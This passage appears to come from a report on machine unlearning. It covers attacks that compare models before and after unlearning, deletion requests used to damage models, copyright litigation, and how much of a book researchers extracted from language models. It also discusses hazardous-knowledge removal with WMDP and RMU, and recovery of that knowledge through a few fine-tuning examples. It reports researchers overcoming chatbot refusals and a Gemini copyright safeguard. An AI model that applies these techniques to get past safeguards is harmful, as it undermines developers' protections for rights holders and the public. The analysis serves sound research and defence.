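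*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui et al., 2026) builds an attack on this principle and measures how well it works. The attacker can query the model before and after unlearning and see its output probabilities, but doesn't know its architecture or the unlearning method. The attacker trains a stand-in model on other data, unlearns part of that data, and records the probability of the correct answer before and after unlearning for deleted, kept and never-used examples. The attacker then trains a small neural network to sort examples into these three groups using those probabilities, and applies it to the real model.

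The network needs both probabilities, or equivalently their difference and their sum. The difference alone can't separate kept records from never-used ones, since it is small for both, and the sum alone does badly at separating deleted records from never-used ones.

The experiments covered three types of image classifier, four image datasets and five unlearning methods. Random guessing among three equally large groups would sort a third of the records correctly. On one of the classifiers, the attack sorted 57% to 96% correctly, depending on the dataset and the method. On a dataset with 100 kinds of image, its F1 score for identifying the deleted images, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 80 to 85 out of 100 after exact unlearning and 68 to 77 after approximate unlearning. The same attack sorted 59% to 74% correctly on a language model that classifies text. That model has only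 70 million parameters and outputs a category, so the result is weak evidence about large chatbots.

A score like this is more dangerous when an attacker targets a particular person than when they search a whole population. Suppose an attack catches 80% of deleted records and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If someone runs it on 10,000 patients, ten of whom asked for deletion, it flags eight of them and about 500 others, so fewer than 2% of the flags are right. But an employer who already believes there is a 50% chance that a particular employee asked for deletion can be 94% sure after a positive result.

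Fu and colleagues found that the attack works better when the operator deletes more data, and only slightly worse when it deletes 0.1% of the training set. But 0.1% of their smaller image datasets is still 50 images, and a single person's posts would be a far smaller share of a language model's training data.

They also found a risk to the people whose images are kept. After the model was retrained without the deleted images, an older attack that uses one model at a time recognised more than 90% of the kept images in one dataset as training data, up from 80%. (The paper gives the later figure as 90.87% in one table and 92.87% in another.) Fu and colleagues suggest that the model fits the remaining data more closely after the deletion. These percentages don't count false alarms, so they would also rise if the attack labelled more images of every kind as training data. However, Fu and colleagues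 also measured a larger distance between the model's outputs for kept images and for the others, which supports their explanation.

Operators can make the comparison less informative, but doing so has drawbacks. Fu and colleagues tried three defences on a small image classifier that its operator retrains after each deletion. The operator can return only the classifier's answer, without a probability. The operator can also train with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network so that it memorizes less. The third defence is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that including or excluding any one record barely changes the probability of any result. A smaller value of its privacy parameter, ε, means stronger protection.

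| Defence | Records the attacker sorts correctly | Model's accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 68% |
| Answer only | 53% | 68% |
| Dropout | 44% | 63% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 5 | 35% | 50% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 34% | 47% |

Hiding the probabilities doesn't make the model worse, but the attack still does much better than guessing. Differential privacy makes the attack almost no better than guessing, but it also makes the model much worse. Fu and colleagues consider dropout the best compromise.

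Another option is to process deletion requests in batches, which Bogen and colleagues mention as a way to reduce the computation needed for retraining. Batching hides whose request caused a particular update, but it may not hide which records were deleted, because larger deletions made the attack more accurate.

Cohen and colleagues argue that people should be free to accept the risk that deletion draws attention to their own data. They can accept that risk only if they know about it. A company that keeps old versions of its model available, or suspects that others have kept those versions' answers, should warn the person requesting deletion before it processes the request.

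### Deletion requests as a weapon

The person who requests a deletion can be the attacker. This attacker is unusual because privacy law may require a company to carry out the deletion, whereas the company could block a suspicious query.

An attacker may request deletions to damage the model. Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, classify such attackers by how many records they can have deleted, what they know about the system, and whether they know or even supplied part of the training data. They tested several unlearning methods on image classifiers. For a model that reads handwritten digits, randomly deleting 30% of the training images and retraining hardly affected accuracy. Randomly deleting only 5% with an approximate method that adds noise to the parameters cut accuracy from 99% to 10%, no better than guessing.

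An attacker who can choose the records needs far fewer. When the deletion requests covered 25 images chosen using the model's output scores, a method that estimates each record's influence on the parameters left the classifier with an average accuracy of about 11%. A model retrained without those images scored 98.7%, so the collapse came from the approximate method rather than the loss of the images. Jasiorski and colleagues repaired much of the damage by training further on the remaining data and some replacement images, though the best result in this case was 93%. They warn that the outcome depends heavily on each method's settings.

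An attacker can also prepare the damage in advance. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* describes an attack in which someone contributes harmful training examples together with others that cancel their effect. The model behaves normally until the attacker asks the operator to delete the second group, and perfect unlearning of that group then completes the attack.

An operator can check that it used the data named in a deletion request, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the records, and can measure the model's accuracy before releasing an update. Neither check stops a requester who owns genuine records and wants to learn about other people's records.

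### When perfect retraining exposes those who stay

Five colleagues give their salaries to a website: €20,000, €30,000, €40,000, €50,000 and €60,000. The website publishes the median, €40,000. The highest earner then deletes her entry. If the website takes the lower of the two middle salaries as the new median, it now publishes €30,000, the exact salary of a colleague who did not request a deletion.

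The median reveals somebody's exact salary even before any deletions, so one could attribute the privacy loss to the median rather than to deletion. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for a task that protects everybody until deletions begin and exposes people afterwards.

In the simplest version, the dataset is a list of numbers from 1 to *n*, with repetitions. The operator reports roughly how many of these numbers occur a number of times that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 (2, 5, 8, 11 and so on). One record can change this total by at most 1, so a little random noise is enough to hide any individual.

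Now suppose that other people have contributed a random half of the numbers, once each, and the attacker wants to know which half. The attacker has contributed 3*n* copies of every number and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a group of numbers and ask the operator to delete two copies of each. The attacker's remaining copies of these numbers now leave a remainder of 1.
2. Read the operator's new total. If somebody else also contributed a number in the group, its remainder is 2 and the operator counts it. Otherwise the operator does not. The total is therefore roughly how many of the group's numbers belong to other people.
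3. Delete one more copy of each number in the group, so that the attacker's copies are again a multiple of 3. Then choose another group.

A single noisy total reveals little, but totals for *n* well-chosen, overlapping groups reveal almost all of the other people's data unless the errors are at least about as large as the square root of *n*. This leak occurs even though the operator has recomputed the result perfectly every time.

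This attacker needs about 3*n*² records, far more than everyone else's combined. Cohen and colleagues remove that weakness by changing the task. They fix the questions in advance and divide them into batches, and the operator answers the batch that matches the number of copies of a special marker record. The attacker only has to delete markers one at a time to make the operator answer every batch. The attack needs ω(1) markers, a number that must grow with the dataset but can grow arbitrarily slowly. An attacker who controls a tiny share of the records can then reconstruct almost all the others.

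This task was designed for the proof and resembles no ordinary product. The attacker must also see a new result after each deletion. The original, deletion-free version would stop an attacker from reconstructing 1% of the records, but it doesn't meet the conventional standard for differential privacy. It can be made to meet that standard, but the attacker then needs more records. The theorem shows that no definition that perfect retraining satisfies, including the (ε, δ) definition of unlearning, can by itself prevent deletions from letting an attacker reconstruct records. It doesn't show that anybody could reconstruct a hospital's records by sending deletion requests to its diagnostic model.

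Some definitions rule out the attack because even perfect retraining does not satisfy them. An operator could release one differentially private result, with enough noise to protect everyone who might ever leave, and then ignore all deletion requests. Deletion-as-compliance requires everything other people see to look as if the person had never contributed. A weaker version lets them see that a deletion took place, but not which of two records it removed. Cohen and colleagues argue that all of these are too strict for many useful services. They forbid a public message board, for example, because other users see a message before its author deletes it.

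Cohen and colleagues propose a definition under which later results must reveal nothing about the remaining people beyond what the first result and the deleted records already reveal. The clinic's total meets this definition because anyone who knows the first total and the deleted bill can work out the second total. The median does not meet it. Some learning algorithms that use the data only through sums can meet it, because the operator can compute noisy sums once and then subtract each deleted record.

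The definition doesn't protect the person who leaves, because the difference between the totals still reveals their bill. An operator that ignores every deletion request also satisfies it, as the paper's median example shows. The definition therefore has to be used alongside a test of deletion.

### A closed chatbot, a medical classifier and an open-weight model

For a *closed chatbot*, the main adversary is a paying user who knows the woman's name and can ask many questions. The operator should test for leaks and extraction, hide probabilities, and withdraw the old version so that users can't easily compare it with the new one. If she objects to the use of her posts, the operator also has to leave them out of the next training run, whatever the tests find, and can use a filter to protect her until then. The EDPB also wants regulators to consider disclosure of the weights, but a company that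 guards them well can argue that few attackers are likely to get them.

The danger of a *medical classifier* is membership inference rather than reproduced text, because presence in the training data of a cancer model can reveal a cancer diagnosis. The likely attacker, such as an insurer or a former employer, already has a copy of the patient's scan or record. One patient is also a larger share of a hospital's dataset than of a chatbot's. The hospital should therefore test for membership inference on the new model alone and on the old and new models together, and leave detailed probabilities out of the output if doctors can work without them. It should also check accuracy after every deletion, since a damaged model harms patients unrelated to the request. If only a few employees can use the classifier, the EDPB's opinion leaves room for testing with less demanding attacks.

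With an *open-weight model*, the operator has to assume an attacker who has both the original and corrected versions, unlimited queries and time to retrain. Article 17 requires a company that has made someone's data public to take reasonable steps to tell others who process it about the request, but the company can't make a stranger delete a file. Publishing a corrected version may make things worse for the woman, because anyone can compare it with the old one to see what changed. To protect her effectively, the company has to act before publication, by leaving out patient forums, removing names, or training with differential privacy. After publication, it can keep her posts out of future models, but it can't honestly promise her nobody will recover them from the old one.

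## Copyright: copies produced in ordinary use and copies held in the model

A novelist learns that a company trained its chatbot on her novel without asking her. She objects to the copying. Anyone can buy the book, so she has no secret to protect, unlike the woman on the patient forum. The company may have copied the novel when it collected its training data, when it trained the model, and whenever the chatbot prints a passage. Unlearning can't undo the first copy. For the other two, the threat model depends on whether the law treats the chatbot's output or the model itself as the infringing copy.

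If only the output can infringe, the company has to control what users receive, and a low leak rate in ordinary use may be enough. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that if the model itself counts as a copy, the company infringes by making it, even if nobody ever asks for the novel. Every download of the weights would then make another copy. The question in that case is whether anyone can extract the novel at all, including an expert hired by the novelist's lawyers.

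Ordinary use is broader in a copyright case than in a privacy case, because someone who asks a chatbot for a song's lyrics isn't attacking it. The company's test questions should therefore include direct requests for the work, as well as questions that might produce a passage by accident.

### What the courts have decided

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court found infringement both in the model's memorisation of the lyrics and in their delivery to a user. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, the court treated both as reproduction. An exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data, but not the training itself.

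According to the court's press release, reprinted in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court held OpenAI responsible rather than its users because simple prompts had produced the lyrics. The court therefore didn't have to decide what would follow if only an elaborate attack could produce them.

HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a case summary, reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. The court accepted that removing training data from a model is difficult but expected OpenAI to prevent further infringements. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that preventing them may require filters, licences or retraining future versions. A filter alone seems unlikely to satisfy the order on storage, because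 it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026).

The same court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, which runs an AI music generator. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty* reports that Suno must stop storing six musical works "as parameters or other data structures" in its model and stop offering that model in Germany. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* notes that the infringement again involved outputs from relatively simple prompts. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* says that the judgment is not final and that OpenAI's appeal was still pending.

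The High Court in London reached the opposite result in November 2025, after the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The court found that the model's weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs, and rejected the claim that the model was an "infringing copy" (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

The two courts heard different arguments, so they disagree less than their results suggest. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. Getty argued that making the weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability had made them in the UK. The London ruling is therefore weak support for a company whose model reproduces a novel when prompted. The judge also gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the legal question "both novel and important",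 according to Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*. A key issue on appeal will be whether a model must store a copy of a work to count as an infringing copy itself.

When Lemley and Cooper wrote in 2026, US courts had not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorized, but they had mostly rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically a "derivative work" of everything in its training data. In two 2025 cases, against Anthropic and Meta, judges held that training a language model can be fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Extracting books from production language models* that neither group of plaintiffs had shown that the model could reproduce substantial parts of their books; a plaintiff with that evidence would have a different case.

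### Was the newspaper using ChatGPT normally?

The argument about ordinary use is clearest in *New York Times v OpenAI*. The newspaper's December 2023 complaint included examples of GPT-4 continuing Times articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts, and that normal people don't use its products this way. The Times said it had simply given the model the openings of its own articles.

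In 2025 the court refused to dismiss the claim that the outputs were substantially similar to the articles. At that stage a US court assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the decision didn't settle whether the prompts were normal. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Unlike the examples each side chose, these could show how often ordinary users receive text from the newspaper.

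If a model reproduces an article when prompted with its opening, that is good evidence of memorization, whether or not many people would type such a prompt. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, though a reader who reaches a paywall can often see the first paragraph and might paste it into a chatbot. An operator should therefore report results from such prompts as a category between plain questions and prompts designed to defeat its safeguards.

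Cooper, Lemley and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They argue that the case for holding the developer liable is stronger if simple prompts produce the copy. They add that someone who runs hundreds or thousands of prompts to get one infringing answer should probably bear some of the responsibility.

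Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to apply the same reasoning to the model itself. On their reading, a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work "with relatively little effort". They think this would be a poor rule and would prefer one based only on outputs. (Lemley has represented defendants in several of these cases, including Meta and Anthropic.) If they are right, even deciding what the model holds means assuming an adversary with a limited budget. Unlearning that only made extraction much harder could then be enough, although the work would technically remain in the weights. The Munich orders against storage offer less support for that approach.

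Unlearning does not affect articles that a chatbot looks up while answering. In *Like Company v Google*, a case before the EU's highest court, an Advocate General, who advises the judges, found that such real-time reuse may infringe press publishers' rights. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* dates the opinion to 3 November 2026 and lists the case as under deliberation. According to Hong's report for Courthouse News, Google's lawyer conceded at the hearing that memorization can't be completely ruled out in statistical systems, but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles.

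### How much of a book researchers can extract

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers had used for training. They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. The first 50 tokens served as the prompt. The researchers then calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50, about 38 words:

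*p* = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99).

This number is usually tiny because it is the product of 50 probabilities. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce the passage only 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if *p* is at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts on average.

To check that threshold, they ran the same test on books published after the models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, which appear in many other places, no passage came close to 0.1%. For one of these books, the most likely passage had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. A probability of 0.1% is therefore strong evidence that the model memorized the passage.

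The figure for a whole book is the share of its text that falls within at least one extracted continuation. The table shows this share for two books at three stricter thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta, the developer of the Llama models.

| Model | Book | *p* at least 1% | *p* at least 10% | *p* at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
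| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Developers trained all three models on Books3, so training on a book doesn't determine how much of it a model memorizes. The models memorized little of most of the 200 books, as with *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B memorized only about 0.6% of passages sampled from the whole collection, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. If a developer says that its model memorizes less than 1% of its training data, a novelist still can't tell how much of her book it memorized.

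A company should therefore test how much of the novel the base model can reproduce before unlearning anything, because there may be little to suppress. But a low score can also come from a weak test, such as one with short prompts. When Cooper and colleagues lengthened the prompts from 50 to 800 tokens, the share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* that they could extract from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

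Nobody would use this test to pirate a book, since the prompts come from the book. In a separate experiment, however, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and recovered a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. They call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

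Commercial chatbots are harder to test because their makers train them to refuse such requests and often filter their answers. Between August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them under US copyright, from four commercial models. Their measure counts only passages that match the book almost word for word, in the right order, for at least 100 words:

share recovered = words in matching passages / words in the book.

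For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they report:

| Model | Share recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank them by risk. Ahmed and colleagues had to overcome refusals in Claude and GPT-4.1, but Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request to continue the text. Most attempts on the 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, though even 4% of this book is about 3,200 words. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after the models' training, and all four models failed at the first step.

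These models are old, and the results are weak evidence about their successors. They do show that a model can refuse to reproduce a book that it still has memorized. They also show what a persistent person could obtain, which differs from what users usually receive. Lemley and Cooper write that the frequency of unintentional copying is "poorly understood" and seldom studied. An operator that relies on the honest-compliance threat model needs to know that frequency, and will probably have to measure it from its own users' conversations.

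### When a measurement exaggerates copying

A careless test can also appear to show copying that didn't happen. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) three commercial models on books, then gave them plot summaries of other books and sampled 100 continuations per excerpt. Its most quoted result is that a fine-tuned model could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the study can't support this figure. The study counts matches as short as five words, whereas researchers usually require about 37. The summaries also contained names, events and phrases from the book, so a model could reproduce a short run of the original by rearranging its prompt. The study also didn't run the same test on books the models had never seen, which would have shown how many matches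 to expect by chance.

Other results in the study support the criticism. It reports that the model reproduced 20–51% of the book in 24 of 243 book-model pairs, even though no single answer in those pairs contained a matching passage longer than 20 words. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories instead of real books, the measure still gave 19.4% for *The Handmaid's Tale*, but the study describes extraction in this setting as near zero.

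Cooper, whose own extraction research uses stricter measures, does not dispute that fine-tuning can reveal memorized text. The study's longest matching passage ran to about 460 words, too long to have come from rearranging a summary. Cooper does question how much of each book the models memorized. Even if a figure of 90% were accurate, the output couldn't replace the book for a reader, because the fragments were scattered among other text and putting them in order would require the original. Cooper estimates that generating the text for GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500.

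Cooper therefore separates three findings that lawyers often treat as one. *Memorization* means the model's weights encode the text. *Extraction* means someone got the text out. *Market substitution* means the extracted text could replace a purchase, which matters for fair use. Evidence for one doesn't necessarily establish the next.

### Close copies and characters

A work can infringe without using identical words, because US courts ask whether it is substantially similar to protected parts of the original. A count of matching words can't answer that question by itself. Lemley and Cooper describe how the test varies by region. One federal appeals court combines an objective comparison with the response of an ordinary observer, while another asks whether the defendant took too much of what appeals to a lay audience.

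Counting exact word matches can understate how much of the novel the chatbot has copied. If it changes one word in every sentence, a search for exact 50-token matches may find nothing, but a reader would recognise the copy immediately. Lemley and Cooper report that many failed attempts at exact extraction had produced near copies. The count can also overstate infringement, because a model may reproduce a copyright notice, a Bible verse or a list of facts at length without infringing the novelist's rights.

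Characters are an even harder case. Ahmed and colleagues often found that text which didn't meet their test for copying still used the book's plot elements, themes and character names. They were right not to count this as extraction in a study of memorization, but copyright can protect a distinctive character as well as the sentences about that character.

For the novelist, the company should use at least two automatic measures and one human judgment. It can search answers for long exact matches, then for long passages that match except for small gaps, and run both searches on a comparable book published after the model's training. Reviewers who know the novel can read a sample of the remaining answers for close paraphrase, distinctive characters and detailed plot. The company should report these results separately, since a filter that blocks exact matches may not block paraphrase or the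 reuse of characters and plot.

### Near access-freeness

Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed a formal alternative in 2023 called *near access-freeness*. Instead of comparing an answer with the novel, it compares the model with a "safe" model trained without access to the novel. In its strictest form, a model *p* is *k*-near access-free for a protected work *C* if, for every answer *y* to a prompt *x*,

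*p*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^*k* · safe_*C*(*y* | *x*).

With *k* = 0, the model is never more likely than the safe model to give any answer. Each increase of 1 in *k* doubles the maximum allowed probability. Suppose the safe model would produce a 50-token passage with probability 10⁻¹⁶, as it was for the most likely passage in the test on an unseen book. With *k* = 10, the other model's probability can be at most about 10⁻¹³, which is negligible. With *k* = 40, it can be about one in 10,000, so a popular chatbot could produce the passage many times a day.

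One way to meet the definition doesn't require a separate safe model for every book. The developer splits the training data into two halves, trains models *q*₁ and *q*₂ on them, and combines the models by taking the smaller of their two probabilities for each answer:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = min{*q*₁(*y* | *x*), *q*₂(*y* | *x*)} / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the novel is only in the first half, *q*₂ is a safe model for it. Since *p* can't exceed *q*₂ / *Z*, the bound holds with *k* = log₂(1/*Z*). When the two models largely agree, *Z* is close to 1 and *k* is small. For long answers they usually agree less, and the guarantee weakens. It also fails if copies of the novel end up in both halves.

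Near access-freeness resembles the (ε, δ) definition of unlearning, but it limits only increases in probability and applies to outputs instead of parameters. The retrained reference can serve as the safe model, so a company could use the formula to judge whether unlearning had made its model nearly as unlikely to output the novel as if it had never been trained on it.

The main objection to near access-freeness is that it measures how much access to a work changed a model's answers, whereas a court also has to decide what an answer took from the work and whether an exception allows it. If fan sites quote whole chapters of the novel, a model trained without the book can still learn them, and both models may print a chapter with high probability. The ratio between those probabilities is then close to 1, which satisfies the bound, but the output may still infringe. Conversely, training on a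 history book may make a model far more likely to state a fact that appears nowhere else. That can violate the bound, although copyright doesn't protect facts.

### Mickey Mouse without Disney's pictures

The image generator CommonCanvas shows why removing a copyright owner's files may not stop infringement. Its developers trained it on images whose creators had released them under Creative Commons licences. It can draw Mickey Mouse even though its training data contained no unlicensed images of him.

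A visitor to a theme park can license her own photograph of someone in a Mickey costume. Her licence doesn't give anyone Disney's rights in the character. A model can learn what Mickey looks like from many such photographs and then draw him in a new scene. (The earliest version of Mickey entered the US public domain in 2024, but Disney still holds rights in later versions.)

If Disney asked an operator to remove its pictures, the operator could retrain without them, pass any test that compares its model with one retrained without the pictures, and still offer a model that draws a protected character. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about Spiderman. To remove him, the operator would have to find every toy, costume and drawing of the character in the training data, and the model might still combine a red suit and a web pattern when a user describes them. If the complaint is about what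 users receive, the operator needs to suppress the character in the output, whatever it removes from the data.

### When an output filter is enough

For a hosted chatbot, a filter may be enough if the infringement is in the output. The operator can compare each answer with the novel, block long matches, and update the filter the same day a new complaint arrives. It should test whether the whole service, including the filter, stays within the leak rate it has set for ordinary questions and plain requests for the text.

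A filter that recognises exact text may miss near copies, and one that recognises a character's name may miss a picture of the character. A persistent user may also get past a filter. Ahmed and colleagues found a way around a Gemini safeguard meant to stop the model from reciting copyrighted material, though few readers would go to that trouble for a novel they could buy cheaply.

A filter might help even if a court finds that the model itself contains a copy. Lemley and Cooper suggest that US courts could treat a copy that nobody can practically extract as *de minimis*, or too trivial to infringe. No court has yet faced such a case, and a study that Lemley and Cooper cite found that de minimis arguments usually fail. The Munich orders weigh against this argument in Germany, so relying on a filter is riskier there unless the appeal succeeds.

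A filter on the company's servers no longer helps once the company publishes the weights, because others can then run the model without it. The company can include a filter with the download or require one in its licence, but it can't make the people who download the model use it.

Publishing a model may also increase the damages. If the model is a copy of a novel, every download may count as distributing the novel. Cooper and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 70B was downloaded about 105,000 times from one website in May 2025 alone. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work without proof of actual loss, and courts can order infringing copies destroyed. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason to treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones, but think a strict reading of the law would do so.

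As with the woman's posts, the company therefore has to act before it publishes the weights. It can leave the novel out of the training data or delete duplicate copies, since duplicates make memorization more likely. It can also test the weights without any filter.

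## Hazardous knowledge: removal that must survive people trying to undo it

Most chatbot users never ask for help with a weapon. If a developer measured how often their questions drew out hazardous knowledge, the rate would be close to zero even for a model with no safeguards. The harm comes from the few people who want to build a weapon, and they will reword their questions, keep trying and, if they can, retrain the model. The honest-compliance threat model excludes these people, so tests based on it can't show whether the removal worked.

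Indistinguishability from a retrained model matters less here than in the privacy case. Nobody suffers if an outsider notices that a developer removed bioweapons knowledge from a model, whereas the woman on the patient forum could suffer if an insurer noticed the deletion. The model may even produce gibberish on the subject, but the removal must resist recovery and cover a whole field of knowledge rather than a list of documents. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, suppression is enough for copyrighted text under standard conditions, but hazardous knowledge requires "true forgetting", which none of the methods in that survey reliably achieves.

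### What each kind of access leaves open

How someone might recover the knowledge depends mainly on how the developer offers the model.

| Deployment | What an attacker can do | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | Ask in many ways, or paste in documents | Filter and log requests, close accounts, replace the model |
| Interface with fine-tuning | All of that, and have the model trained on uploaded examples | Screen the examples, test the resulting model, unlearn again before serving it |
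| Open weights | Retrain or edit the model, remove any filter, pass the result on | Nothing about copies that people have already downloaded |

The middle row is easy to overlook. A company may keep its weights secret and still let customers train their own versions of the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that such services can override the safeguards of a hosted model. (The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.)

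For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups of people. Ordinary users run published tools without changing the weights. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on one machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully, and well-resourced actors have money and computing power comparable to the original developer's. These groups can help one another, for example when a professional team removes the safeguards once and publishes the resulting model for ordinary users to download.

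A developer that bases the attacker's budget on a typical attacker's resources will therefore set it too low. It should use the budget of the most capable group likely to share its work. The largest models are a partial exception because they need so much computing power that ordinary users can't easily run even a stripped copy. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

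Hosting a model, unlike releasing its weights, also lets the operator compromise by serving the unlearned model to the public and the base model to people it has vetted, such as virologists and security researchers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) recommend this in *The WMDP Benchmark* because much hazardous knowledge is also useful for defence. The operator then has to verify who its customers are and what they intend.

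### WMDP, RMU and the meaning of 25%

Li and colleagues wanted a public way to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing any. Their Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, is a set of four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. It cost more than $200,000 to develop, and the released version has 3,668 questions, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material, such as earlier steps in the research or single components of a larger task. Specialists removed questions they considered too sensitive.

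Li and colleagues kept 122 of the sensitive biology questions private and used them to check whether WMDP is a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. A low score on WMDP therefore suggests that a model lacks the more dangerous knowledge too. But building a weapon also takes planning and practical skill, so a high score doesn't show that a model could help anyone build one.

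The best-known method for lowering the score is RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, which the same group introduced in 2024. Each layer of a language model turns the text it has read so far into a list of numbers, called a representation, and later layers use it to predict the next word. RMU chooses one random list of numbers, *u*, and a strength, *c*. It then trains the model to make this sum as small as possible:

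average of ‖*h*(hazardous text) − *c*·*u*‖² + α · average of ‖*h*(ordinary text) − *h*₀(ordinary text)‖²,

where *h* is the representation at a chosen layer of the model in training, *h*₀ is the same layer's representation in the original model, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part pushes every hazardous passage towards the same meaningless point. The second keeps ordinary text where it was.

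*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) illustrates the effect with an invented author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If the representations of both facts end up at the same point, the later layers receive the same input for each, and the model must give the same answer about both parents or none at all. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows that RMU also lowers the model's confidence in its next word, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. Neither term in RMU's training loss requires the later layers to lose anything they have stored, so RMU can succeed by scrambling the representations that reach them.

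On a model with 7 billion parameters, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, while accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The biology score was close to chance, which suggested that the model had lost the knowledge. Li and colleagues found further evidence in tests of an early version of the method. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity identified the right answers barely more often than chance. An automated search for a prompt that would unlock the knowledge failed after 2,500 steps, though it had needed fewer than 50 on the original model. Shkabrii and colleagues still use chance accuracy, 25%, as the target for WMDP.

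A score near 25% is weaker evidence of forgetting than it seems, because a model that has the knowledge but can't retrieve it may guess, just as a model without the knowledge may. A model without the knowledge can also score higher. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option gives 46% on the biology questions. A model that knows no biology but uses this trick would seem to have forgotten little, while a model that scores 25% may be too disrupted to use it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also tested their models on the 868 questions left after removing those that three other models could all answer from the options alone.

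The early version also removed knowledge it was not meant to remove, enough that a hospital or a security team would notice. Accuracy on general virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, below chance, and accuracy on computer security fell from 63% to 50%.

### Five examples

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports the attack on this RMU model in which five examples restored 94% of the lost accuracy. Those examples came from the forget set, although Feng and colleagues mistakenly say they came from the retain set. Ten retain-set examples of harmless biology raised the model's accuracy to 61.6%, recovering 92% of the loss. Łucki and colleagues ran the same tests on a second unlearning method, NPO, which lowers the probability of the hazardous answers, and on ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse.

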